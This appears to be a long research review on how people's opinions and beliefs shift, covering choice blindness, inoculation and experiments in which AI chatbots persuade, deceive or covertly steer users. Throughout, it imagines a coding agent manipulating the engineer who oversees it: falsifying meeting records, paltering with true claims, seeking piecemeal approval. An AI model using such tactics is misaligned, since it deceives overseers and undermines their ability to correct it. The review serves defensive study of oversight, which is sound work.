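People can also be wrong about their own opinions. In choice blindness studies, an experimenter secretly changes a choice that someone has just made, then asks them to explain it. Many people don't notice the change and give reasons for a choice they never made.

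Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, studied voters during a close Swedish election. The voters said which coalition they favoured and filled in a survey on issues that divided the two sides. The researchers altered the answers by sleight of hand to match the opposing side, then asked the voters to explain them. The voters noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted a summary score that put them in the opposing camp. Almost half then said they were open to voting for the other coalition, whereas ordinary polls had found at most 10% of voters open to switching.

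The change in voting intentions may not be general. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no such change in Argentina. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they had not noticed the switch, so some trace of the original opinion seems to have survived. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates "at least momentarily", which leaves open whether the change lasted.

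A persuader can exploit choice blindness without making an argument, just by controlling the record of what someone said earlier. If a coding agent writes the minutes of its discussions with an engineer, it could falsely tell her that she accepted the missing lock last week, and she might start defending the decision. Keeping her own notes where the agent can't edit them would be a simple safeguard.

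### Values and strong opinions

People conformed to a group on political opinions about as readily as on judgments of lines. Franzen and Mader asked their Swiss students five political questions after the line task, and the hired majority answered "yes" in some sessions and "no" in others. When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of the real subjects agreed, compared with 29% when the group said they should not. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points. The students answered aloud, so they may have gone along with the group without changing their minds, and they may never have thought much about some of the questions.

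Psychologists use "attitude strength" for the qualities that make an opinion last and resist attack, such as how certain someone is of it and how much it matters to them. The Argentine study found that answers people held with high confidence were very hard to manipulate. Linda Skitka and her colleagues argue that moral conviction, the sense that a position is a matter of basic right and wrong, has an effect beyond that of attitude strength. In one of their experiments, people who opposed torture learned that everyone else in their group supported it. Those who saw their opposition as a moral conviction conformed less, even after the researchers allowed for the attitude's strength and importance. The researchers could not assign convictions at random, so some other difference between these people might explain the result.

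Andrew Luttrell and colleagues found in 2019 that people who held an attitude on moral grounds resisted practical counterarguments well, but that much of this advantage disappeared when the counterarguments were also moral. The Peking cellmates seem to have exploited the same weakness by appealing to their prisoners' own ideals.

A moral view may also be less settled than it feels. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* tested choice blindness with statements about moral principles and current moral issues. Of 160 people, 69% accepted at least one of two reversed answers as their own, and about half argued for the opposite of what they had marked. They had ticked a box on a survey only minutes before, which is very different from having lived by a principle for years. The experiment is best read as a reason for caution about survey answers, including those that companies collect to find out which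 values an AI system should follow.

An overseer's firm moral limits, such as a refusal to hide a fault from customers, will probably hold up better under pressure than her opinion on a trade-off she has never considered.

### Overrating one's own resistance

Asch noticed that his subjects credited themselves for their independence, even when he had changed the situation in a way that clearly helped them resist. Franzen and Mader give some reason to think these subjects were wrong. They measured intelligence, self-esteem, need for approval and five broad personality traits, and only openness to experience clearly predicted who would resist.

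Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues studied this overconfidence in 2002. They taught students to spot advertisements that misuse authority, such as one in which an actor dressed as an expert recommends something he knows nothing about. The students thought such advertisements influenced other people more than themselves, and telling them that they were vulnerable too did little to help them resist. Deceptive advertisements persuaded students less when the researchers first had them rate a misleading one and then pointed out that they had just found it convincing.

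A company could do the same with its overseers. It could have an AI system argue for a bad change, then show anyone who approved the change what they had missed. A lecture on manipulation would probably leave most of them thinking it applied to their colleagues rather than to themselves.

### Inoculation

Whether people can learn to resist persuasion became a political question after the Korean War. Some Americans blamed the conduct of prisoners of war on ignorance of their country's ideals and wanted schools to teach more patriotism. The psychologist William McGuire thought this could backfire. A person who has heard only one side of a question may hold a belief firmly without knowing how to defend it, much as someone raised in a germ-free room looks healthy until the first infection. *Preempting Performance Challenges* also traces his theory to earlier experiments in which messages giving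 both sides of a question left people better able to resist later attacks.

In the early 1960s McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested the idea on beliefs that almost nobody had heard anyone dispute, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. One essay attacking such a belief cut average agreement from above 12 to below 7 on a 15-point scale. Reading arguments in favour of the belief beforehand hardly reduced the drop. Among students who had first read objections together with rebuttals, average agreement stayed above 10. McGuire called this inoculation, because a weak dose of the attack prepared people for a stronger one.

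This suggests that an overseer's confidence in a belief is a poor guide to whether it will withstand persuasion. The engineer may be certain that a customer's record should stay locked during payment because everyone she has worked with agrees. She may never have heard a good argument for removing the lock until the agent makes one.

Modern inoculation usually combines a warning that someone may try to mislead people with examples of how. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, ran five trials with 11,759 participants to test how long the protection lasts. In one trial, people read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the climate. Among people who had no inoculation, the average estimate of the share of scientists who agree fell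 from 84% to 80%. Among those who had first read an inoculating text, it rose from 85% to 92%. The table gives the effects of the three formats in standard deviations, relative to no inoculation.

| Format | Straight away | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the climate petition | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game about common misleading techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |
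| Short video about emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 |

By this measure, the text kept about half its effect after a week and 38% after a month. The video's figures are less certain, because in another of the trials its effect was no longer significant within two weeks. The text probably did better partly because it prepared people for the exact claim they were about to meet, while the video and the game taught techniques that people then had to recognise in new material.

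How long the protection lasted depended mostly on how much people remembered. A follow-up video that reviewed the lesson after nine days raised the effect at one month to 0.44, while one that only stressed the threat of misinformation left it at 0.26. Testing people may serve the same purpose. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* cites an earlier experiment in which the benefit of a 15-minute game was gone after two months, but lasted at least three in people who were tested repeatedly.

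Inoculation can also make people distrust everything. The test of the game counted lower ratings for misleading posts as success, so someone who had become suspicious of all posts would have scored well. The video trials avoided this problem by measuring how well people told manipulative posts from neutral ones.

The researchers wrote the messages for these trials in advance, so the petition did not change in response to readers' rebuttals. An AI system could read an overseer's objections and write a new argument that avoided them.

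## Experiments in which AI changes opinions and choices

Unlike a printed petition or a video, an AI system in conversation can answer each objection as it comes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* measured how much conversation adds. British adults who read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved 6.1 percentage points towards its position on a political issue, and those who discussed the issue with the same model moved about 3 points further. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but the British experiments had 76,977 participants, enough to detect a difference of this size.

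### AI against skilled humans

Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people to compare AI and human persuaders. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with an AI model, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that kept to a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The debaters had chosen the ten proposals they expected to argue best. The researchers instructed the AI models to rely on facts and evidence.

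The table gives each group's persuasive effect and AI's lead over it, in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
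| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition, with 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's own effect was about 13 points. The skilled humans had an incentive to persuade, since the best in each group could win up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than AI's average. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans.

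The coaching tool let debaters question the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point. They could also reread their old conversations, each marked with how far it had moved the listener. Afterward, the debaters wrote longer messages with 54% more checkable claims, but they were only about 1 point more persuasive than before, a difference that could be due to chance.

AI lost its lead when it had to reply more slowly and write shorter messages. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI models produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words, the estimated difference in persuasiveness between the models and the coached debaters was zero, give or take 1.7 points.

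A company could limit its coding agent in the same way. This would give the engineer more time to think, but the agent would still argue as well as a coached champion. Under the limits, the AI models lost only about 4 of their roughly 13 points.

### Why more claims persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive because it fits more checkable claims into a conversation. The models made about 37 claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers controlled for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

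Listeners' ratings fit this account. With the limits on AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned fell by about 12 points each, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7. But the limits changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't show that the number of claims alone caused the difference. In a direct comparison, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words was.

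Each additional claim seems to add less than the one before. Without limits, the models made 25 more claims and were 4.2 points more persuasive, or about 0.17 points per extra claim. In the 2025 experiments, where conversations mostly contained fewer claims, the figure was about 0.30 points per claim.

Making more claims may persuade people because each claim adds a little weight, or because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular listener. People could also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. This last possibility would worry an overseer most, because a persuader can produce a long list for almost any conclusion.

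Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded listeners about equally, so listeners' responses did little to reward accuracy. Listeners were also just as likely to feel they had learned a lot when the claims were inaccurate. However, lying does not seem to help in itself. In the 2025 experiments, one model made more false claims when instructed to make up facts than when simply instructed to use information, but it was no more persuasive.

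Pushing a model to supply more facts can make it less accurate. When instructed to use information, GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. An agent could therefore mislead an engineer even if no one had trained or told it to deceive her.

### What makes one AI model more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The models were current up to May 2025, so the comparisons between methods are now more useful than individual models' scores.

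Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. But this pattern was not clear among commercial models, which their developers had trained further in different ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

**Training.** The researchers trained a second model on past conversations to predict which reply would shift a listener most. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point shift that open models achieved without it, and it made a small model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations did not clearly help.

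**Instructions.** Telling a model to provide information raised its effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values was less effective than the basic instruction.

**Personal details.** Giving the models the listener's opinion, reasons and background increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the success of the Peking cellmates, who studied one prisoner for months, because the models had only a short written explanation and a few facts such as age and party. The experiments don't show what a persuader could do with a year of someone's conversations.

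The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

The method of choosing among draft replies matters most for oversight. If a company trains an agent on whether engineers approve its requests, the training also selects for replies that win approval, so the agent can become persuasive without anyone intending it.

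### Voters and candidates

People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about an obscure policy. Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in 2025. Their experiments covered elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. In the American election experiment, 2,306 people each talked to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris.

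The chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters nearly four points towards her on a 100-point scale, as Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions*. This was about four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around ten points, according to Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Trump and Harris, though the countries differ in many other ways.

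The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but this knowledge was not enough to stop the attempt from working.

### Belief from one message to the next

Most of these experiments measured opinions only before and after a conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message. The persuader was OpenAI's GPT-5, and the topics included whether social media is making people stupid.

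The researchers sorted 84 people into two groups by how their beliefs had changed. The beliefs of 44 people shifted by an average of 4% of the scale, while those of the other 40 shifted by an average of 44%. People in the second group typically shifted a lot early in the conversation, then moved part of the way back.

There may not be two kinds of people, because the sorting method divides any set of people into as many groups as researchers ask for. The sample was also small, and asking people for a number after every message may have changed their responses. Still, people clearly differed greatly, so an average shift would be a poor guide to how many overseers an agent could persuade.

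The early peak is also a reason not to let an agent ask for approval as soon as it has persuaded someone. After a few more minutes of discussion, some people might move partway back to their original view, even if the agent keeps arguing.

### Moral advice with and without reasons

Facts and evidence did most to change political opinions, but people may need much less to change a moral judgment. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online.

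In the first study, 189 people read advice from GPT-4o that favoured either keeping the promise or taking the money. Those who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second study, 490 people saw the AI answer other questions before it advised them on the dilemma. Half of them saw absurd answers. For example, the AI told someone with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and to keep three kinds of potted plant. People rated this AI far lower, but its advice about the dilemma moved them about as much as the same advice from a competent AI.

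In the third study, 663 people saw a recommendation to take the money. It came with sensible reasons, with only a restatement of the dilemma, or with ridiculous reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points toward taking the money, and sensible reasons did not clearly add to this. The ridiculous reasons moved people about 7 points away from taking it.

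Landes and colleagues conclude that people checked whether the advice seemed good enough and deferred to it if it did. This fits the results, though people may also have come up with their own reasons for an option once the AI had named it. A hundred dollars is a small temptation, and people may defer less on moral questions they care about. But the second study is troubling for oversight because people noticed that the adviser was bad and did not use that knowledge when it next gave advice. An engineer may remember that an agent was wrong last week and still accept today's recommendation because nothing in it looks odd.

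*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI but still tended to adjust their moral judgments towards the AI's advice, so the gap between trust and influence may be widespread.

### Getting people to act

In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, effects on opinions and on signing did not go together. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website and give their name and email address.

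Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue improved opinions of a petition the most but increased the share of people who signed it the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign increased that share by 21.2 points, and getting them to agree to small steps first increased it by 20.6. A model that could mix all the strategies increased it by 23.7. In conditions where people said they had learned more, opinions changed more, but signing did not increase more.

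All eight strategies worked fairly well, so an overseer can't protect herself by watching for just one of them. An agent might get its approval without convincing the engineer that the missing lock is safe. It could offer to walk her through the release form, or ask her to approve the harmless parts of the change first.

AI also beat professionals at raising money. In the last of the experiments with human experts, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The professionals were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and about 21p more after talking to AI. People had little to lose by giving away part of £1 or signing a petition, so these results may not carry over to decisions with serious consequences. These choices are closer to clicking to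 approve a routine request, where the person also has little to lose at the time.

### How long the change lasts

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the voter study, roughly a third of AI's effect remained after more than a month, a little less than the 36% to 42% that remained in the 2025 British experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again, typically after 10 months, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

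If the effect shrank to 40% of its size each month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, so a small part seems to last much longer than the rest. This comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and issues.

These follow-ups measured how much of a conversation's effect remained when the persuader did not return. Nobody in these experiments argued with an AI repeatedly about the same issue for months, so they don't show what happens when the persuader returns every month, or every hour. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 12.9 points and 40% of the total remains by the next. The effect would build up to 12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 21.5 points after each conversation, and fall to about 8.6 before the next. But the tenth conversation may work less well than the first because the persuader has used its best arguments, or better because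 the listener has come to trust it.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports the field trial that comes closest to testing a persistent persuader. Its 3,160 American participants used a chatbot for four weeks. Then one group's chatbot began to argue against their view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single open argument about the policy at the end, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The covert effect did not clearly grow from week to week, and people likely to have more of the covert conversations were no more persuaded than others.

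This is good evidence that occasional hints do little. It is weaker evidence about repeated argument, because the chatbot typically devoted only 54 words per conversation to the policy, about a quarter as many as in the open argument, and had to avoid arousing suspicion. A coding agent that needs approval can argue at full length each time it asks.

### Labels and warnings

Telling people that AI wrote a message does little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about policies moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Some people saw a label saying that either AI or a human had written the message, and 94.6% of them believed the label. It had no significant effect on how much their opinions changed or how accurate they thought the message was.

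Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated the same arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. But people can give an argument a lower rating and still be influenced by it, as they were with the moral advice.

Warning people about the AI's purpose worked much better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that AI models can have instructions to persuade and may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the AI would argue for had no detectable further effect.

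The warning gave people a reason to look for what the AI had left out, while a label only tells them who wrote a message, which is no particular reason to doubt it. The warning may also have made some people reluctant to admit that they had changed their minds. Like the inoculation game, it may have made people suspicious of sound advice as well, but the experiments did not test this. People saw the warning just before the conversation, and someone who sees the same notice before every request may soon stop reading it.

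### Who resisted

In a typical condition of the 2025 British experiments, AI moved people by 9.4 points overall and by 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at the start, so disagreeing with a persuader is not much protection by itself. The difference is partly due to the scale, since someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points.

Holding a strong view might help protect people against persuasion. In the trial of the covert chatbot, the open argument seemed to move people with more extreme views somewhat less, but the result depended on how the researchers analysed the data. Orchinik and Rand also cite earlier findings that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it. Distrust may not be the cause, because making an AI adviser look incompetent did not reduce the influence of its moral advice.

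Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 traits changed AI's lead over human persuaders, which is separate from how far AI moved people. Only two made a reliable difference. The lead was 8.7 points among people who agreed relatively little with the proposal beforehand and 3.7 among those who agreed relatively strongly. It was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

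The second result does not establish that knowledge protects people from AI, because AI's lead over humans could also shrink if humans were more persuasive with better-informed people. For example, if AI moved both groups by 13 points, while humans moved the less informed by 6.0 and the better informed by 7.6, AI's lead would fall from 7.0 to 5.4 even though knowledge gave no protection against AI. The participants were also members of the public discussing national policy, and most knew far less about their topic than an engineer knows about a payment system she has worked on for three years. The engineer can also check some of what the agent tells her.

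## Whether people notice when an AI misleads them about facts

Factual claims can be checked, unlike political opinions, which have no agreed right answer. An engineer can defend herself against a coding agent's false claim about her payment service if she already knows the answer, notices that the agent is misleading her, or looks it up.

### Truthful and deceptive advice in a quiz

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave Americans a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some people worked alone. The rest discussed every question by text with an adviser, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who could win a bonus for being persuasive. For each question, the adviser was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that the adviser might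 be an AI and might not be helpful.

Some questions were ordinary trivia, some paired a real answer with an invented one (was it the Incas or the "Shiamesh" who had no written language?), and some asked for forecasts (will New York be warmer in two weeks?). The advisers lied freely. When one quiz taker was unsure whether Charles Darwin had sailed on the Beagle, Claude replied that the ship was the Endeavour and claimed to remember this from a history of science class.

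The table shows the share of correct answers, with the difference from people working alone in percentage points.

| Adviser | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid humans | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |

The most accurate quiz takers won £10, twice the basic fee, so bad advice also lowered what people could expect to earn. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions, people working alone answered 75.3% of the questions correctly. Truthful advice raised this to 83.6% and deceptive advice lowered it to 57.8%.

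Claude's lies seem to have affected accuracy more than its truthful advice did, but there were also more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. People working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Truthful advice removed about 41% of those errors, while lies spoiled only about 22% of the answers people would otherwise have got right, so by this measure truth was nearly twice as effective. People who got truthful advice half the time and lies the other half did no better overall than people working alone. They were more confident in their answers, however, averaging 79% compared with 67% for people with no adviser.

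Knowing the answer protected people less than one might expect. On each of 12 of the 54 questions, more than 90% of people working alone chose the right answer. Judging from the published averages, people chose the wrong answer to these questions roughly 30% of the time when Claude argued for it. But someone can pick the right answer from two without being sure of it, so an engineer may be better protected on questions about her own module, which she knows more firmly.

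People became somewhat harder to fool. With each question, they accepted Claude's wrong answers about 1.6 percentage points less often, a drop of about 14 points from the first question to the last. They kept accepting its right answers at about the same rate. Human advisers lost no influence, whether their answers were right or wrong.

Catching the AI in a lie may explain part of this. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for cases where a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After such a case, people followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Better-informed people are more likely to catch a lie and more likely to reject the next one, which could produce the same pattern. But the same comparison for human advisers showed almost no difference, so knowledge is probably not the whole explanation.

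In the experiment on moral advice, by contrast, people who had seen an AI give absurd answers still followed its next recommendation. The quiz takers had money at stake and had just watched the adviser argue confidently against something they knew. An agent that lied to the engineer only when she didn't know the answer would give her no such warning.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

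In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average. The reduction had not faded two months later, which is unusual for AI persuasion. The result seemed to show that people respond to good evidence even on subjects where they are thought to ignore it. But the AI had argued only for the truth, so the trial could not show whether it would have been as persuasive arguing for a falsehood.

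*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued for or against the theory, usually for five to ten minutes. In three of the four experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

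| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

Truth had no consistent advantage in these averages. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after standard GPT-4o supplied some invented evidence.

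People also showed little sign of suspicion. In the first two experiments, those who heard the AI argue for a conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than did those who heard it argue against one, and they thought it no more biased. They had chosen theories they already found partly believable, so they may have enjoyed being agreed with. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no connection between inaccurate claims and listeners' suspicion that their partner was making things up.

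Arguing for the truth worked better on two other measures. In the experiment with unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was clearly different from zero.

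Nobody posted anything, but people seem to be more careful about claims they have to put their name to. A company might use this by requiring an engineer to explain in writing to her colleagues why she thinks a change is safe, which is much more demanding than clicking "approve".

### Misleading people with true statements

Most of what GPT-4o said in favour of conspiracy theories was accurate. Even without safeguards, only about a quarter of its relevant claims were clearly false. Costello and colleagues found that belief in the theory still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, in each of the first two experiments. The model could mislead by paltering, which means picking out suspicious facts, leaving out the context and letting the listener draw the wrong conclusion.

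A coding agent could also mislead an engineer with true statements. It might tell her that all the tests pass, that the lock slows down payments and that other companies have removed similar locks. All three could be true even if no test covers the case where two retries overlap. Checking each claim separately would make her more confident in removing the lock, even if doing so is a mistake. She would have to check whether the lock is safe to remove, by running two overlapping retries without it and seeing whether a customer's record survives.

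Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, without clearly weakening its arguments against them. In about 15% of conversations it did not really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. Even without this instruction, GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued the other way when told to promote a theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. These safeguards protect people only if the model follows them, and an overseer can't assume that of a system she is checking.

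### What correction achieved

Everyone who had heard the AI argue for a conspiracy theory learned afterwards that it might have used false information. They then talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The participant who had become 99% sure about the chemicals ended at 10%.

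In the last experiment, people who had heard the case *against* their theory also got a correction, but it did not undo the effect of the first conversation. The correction therefore did more than make people doubt whatever they had just heard.

This is the best evidence so far that factual judgments can recover from AI persuasion, but the conditions were very favourable. The correction came within minutes, before anyone had acted on the false belief or defended it to friends. People may also have felt some pressure to give the answer the researchers now clearly considered right. The second AI had been told that the first had instructions to mislead, whereas an engineer's company would first have to find out that the agent had misled her. We also don't know how long the false beliefs would have lasted without correction, because the researchers could not ethically leave people misinformed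 for two months.

### Steering that people did not notice

An AI can also mislead someone about its own aims by presenting a sales pitch as neutral advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five AI models.

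To measure detection, the researchers asked people whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
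| Chatbot listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Most people did not suspect the chatbot of bias. Only 22% of those it openly tried to persuade said they had noticed any, and 15% did when it tried to hide what it was doing. Those who noticed bias could usually tell which books the chatbot had favoured. They were right 80% of the time in the first case and 68% in the second.

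The warning and labels made little difference to what people chose, and the small drop could be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand's warning, which roughly halved persuasion, told people that an AI might present only one side, whereas these labels only marked which books were sponsored. People also had less reason to resist, because the sponsored books were picked at random and choosing one was not a mistake the way a wrong quiz answer is.

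The chatbots rarely told outright lies. They wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about its rivals, and they attached doubts and warnings to the rivals. People chose sponsored books most often in conversations where the chatbot criticized the alternatives or described them flatly. Nobody randomly assigned these tactics, so they may not have caused the choices. Still, an engineer could easily miss them. If the agent describes its own fix in four paragraphs and the safer one in a single discouraging sentence, she may not think to ask more about the safer one.

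Learning about the promotion afterwards changed few minds. People could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and about a third kept the book. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had talked with a persuasive chatbot. That is roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Salvi and colleagues see the small drop as a sign of real conviction. It may also mean that people thought their book was decent regardless of who paid to promote it.

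In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o advised 1,035 people in the US and UK on everyday problems in areas such as money, privacy and relationships. In some conversations it secretly served its owner, for example by making people more dependent on it or encouraging them to spend. In others it had a hidden aim that was good for the user, such as encouraging them to seek support from friends, or no hidden aim.

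The AI moved people's beliefs by about 10 points out of 100 in the intended direction when its aims were harmful, but had no clear effect when they were helpful. Giving it a profile of the user made no clear difference. Many people probably already agreed with the helpful message, which left little room to move them further, so these results don't show that harmful advice is more persuasive in itself. Some of the statements concerned questions with no settled answer, such as whether AI can provide emotional support, so a change in belief was not always an error.

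If people seldom notice steering, a company might use software to detect it. Shen and colleagues applied several existing tests for manipulative or deceptive language to the conversations. Only one was significantly related to how far people's beliefs had moved, and the correlation was just 0.14. AI models that read a conversation and predicted the person's new belief did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Their predictions were still wrong by about 15 points on average, so they might help a company decide which conversations to review but could not show whether a particular engineer had been misled.

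### Chatbots and eyewitness memory

People can use what they know to catch a false claim only if they remember it correctly. In a 2024 experiment, Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Elizabeth Loftus, showed 200 people a video of a crime. Some of them then answered questions about it, five of which contained false suggestions. People questioned by a chatbot that confirmed their wrong answers formed about 1.7 times as many false memories as people who took a written survey, and about three times as many as a control group. A week later, the number of false memories in the chatbot group had not fallen.

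These people had seen the event only minutes before the chatbot questioned them. Older research had already found that suggestive questions distort memory, but a chatbot can also agree with someone's mistake and build on it, which isn't possible in a written survey. An engineer may be at similar risk if an agent asks why her team removed a safety check in March, when the team had only discussed removing it.

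### Looking the matter up

In one of the quiz chats, Claude truthfully argued that New Zealand lies southeast of Australia and suggested checking Google Maps. The quiz taker eventually agreed, but wrote that they had only tried to picture the map and had not looked at it. The rules forbade web searches, and Salvi and colleagues likewise asked their book buyers not to search for more information. These experiments therefore show how people cope with only their own knowledge and suspicion, whereas a careful engineer could also look things up.

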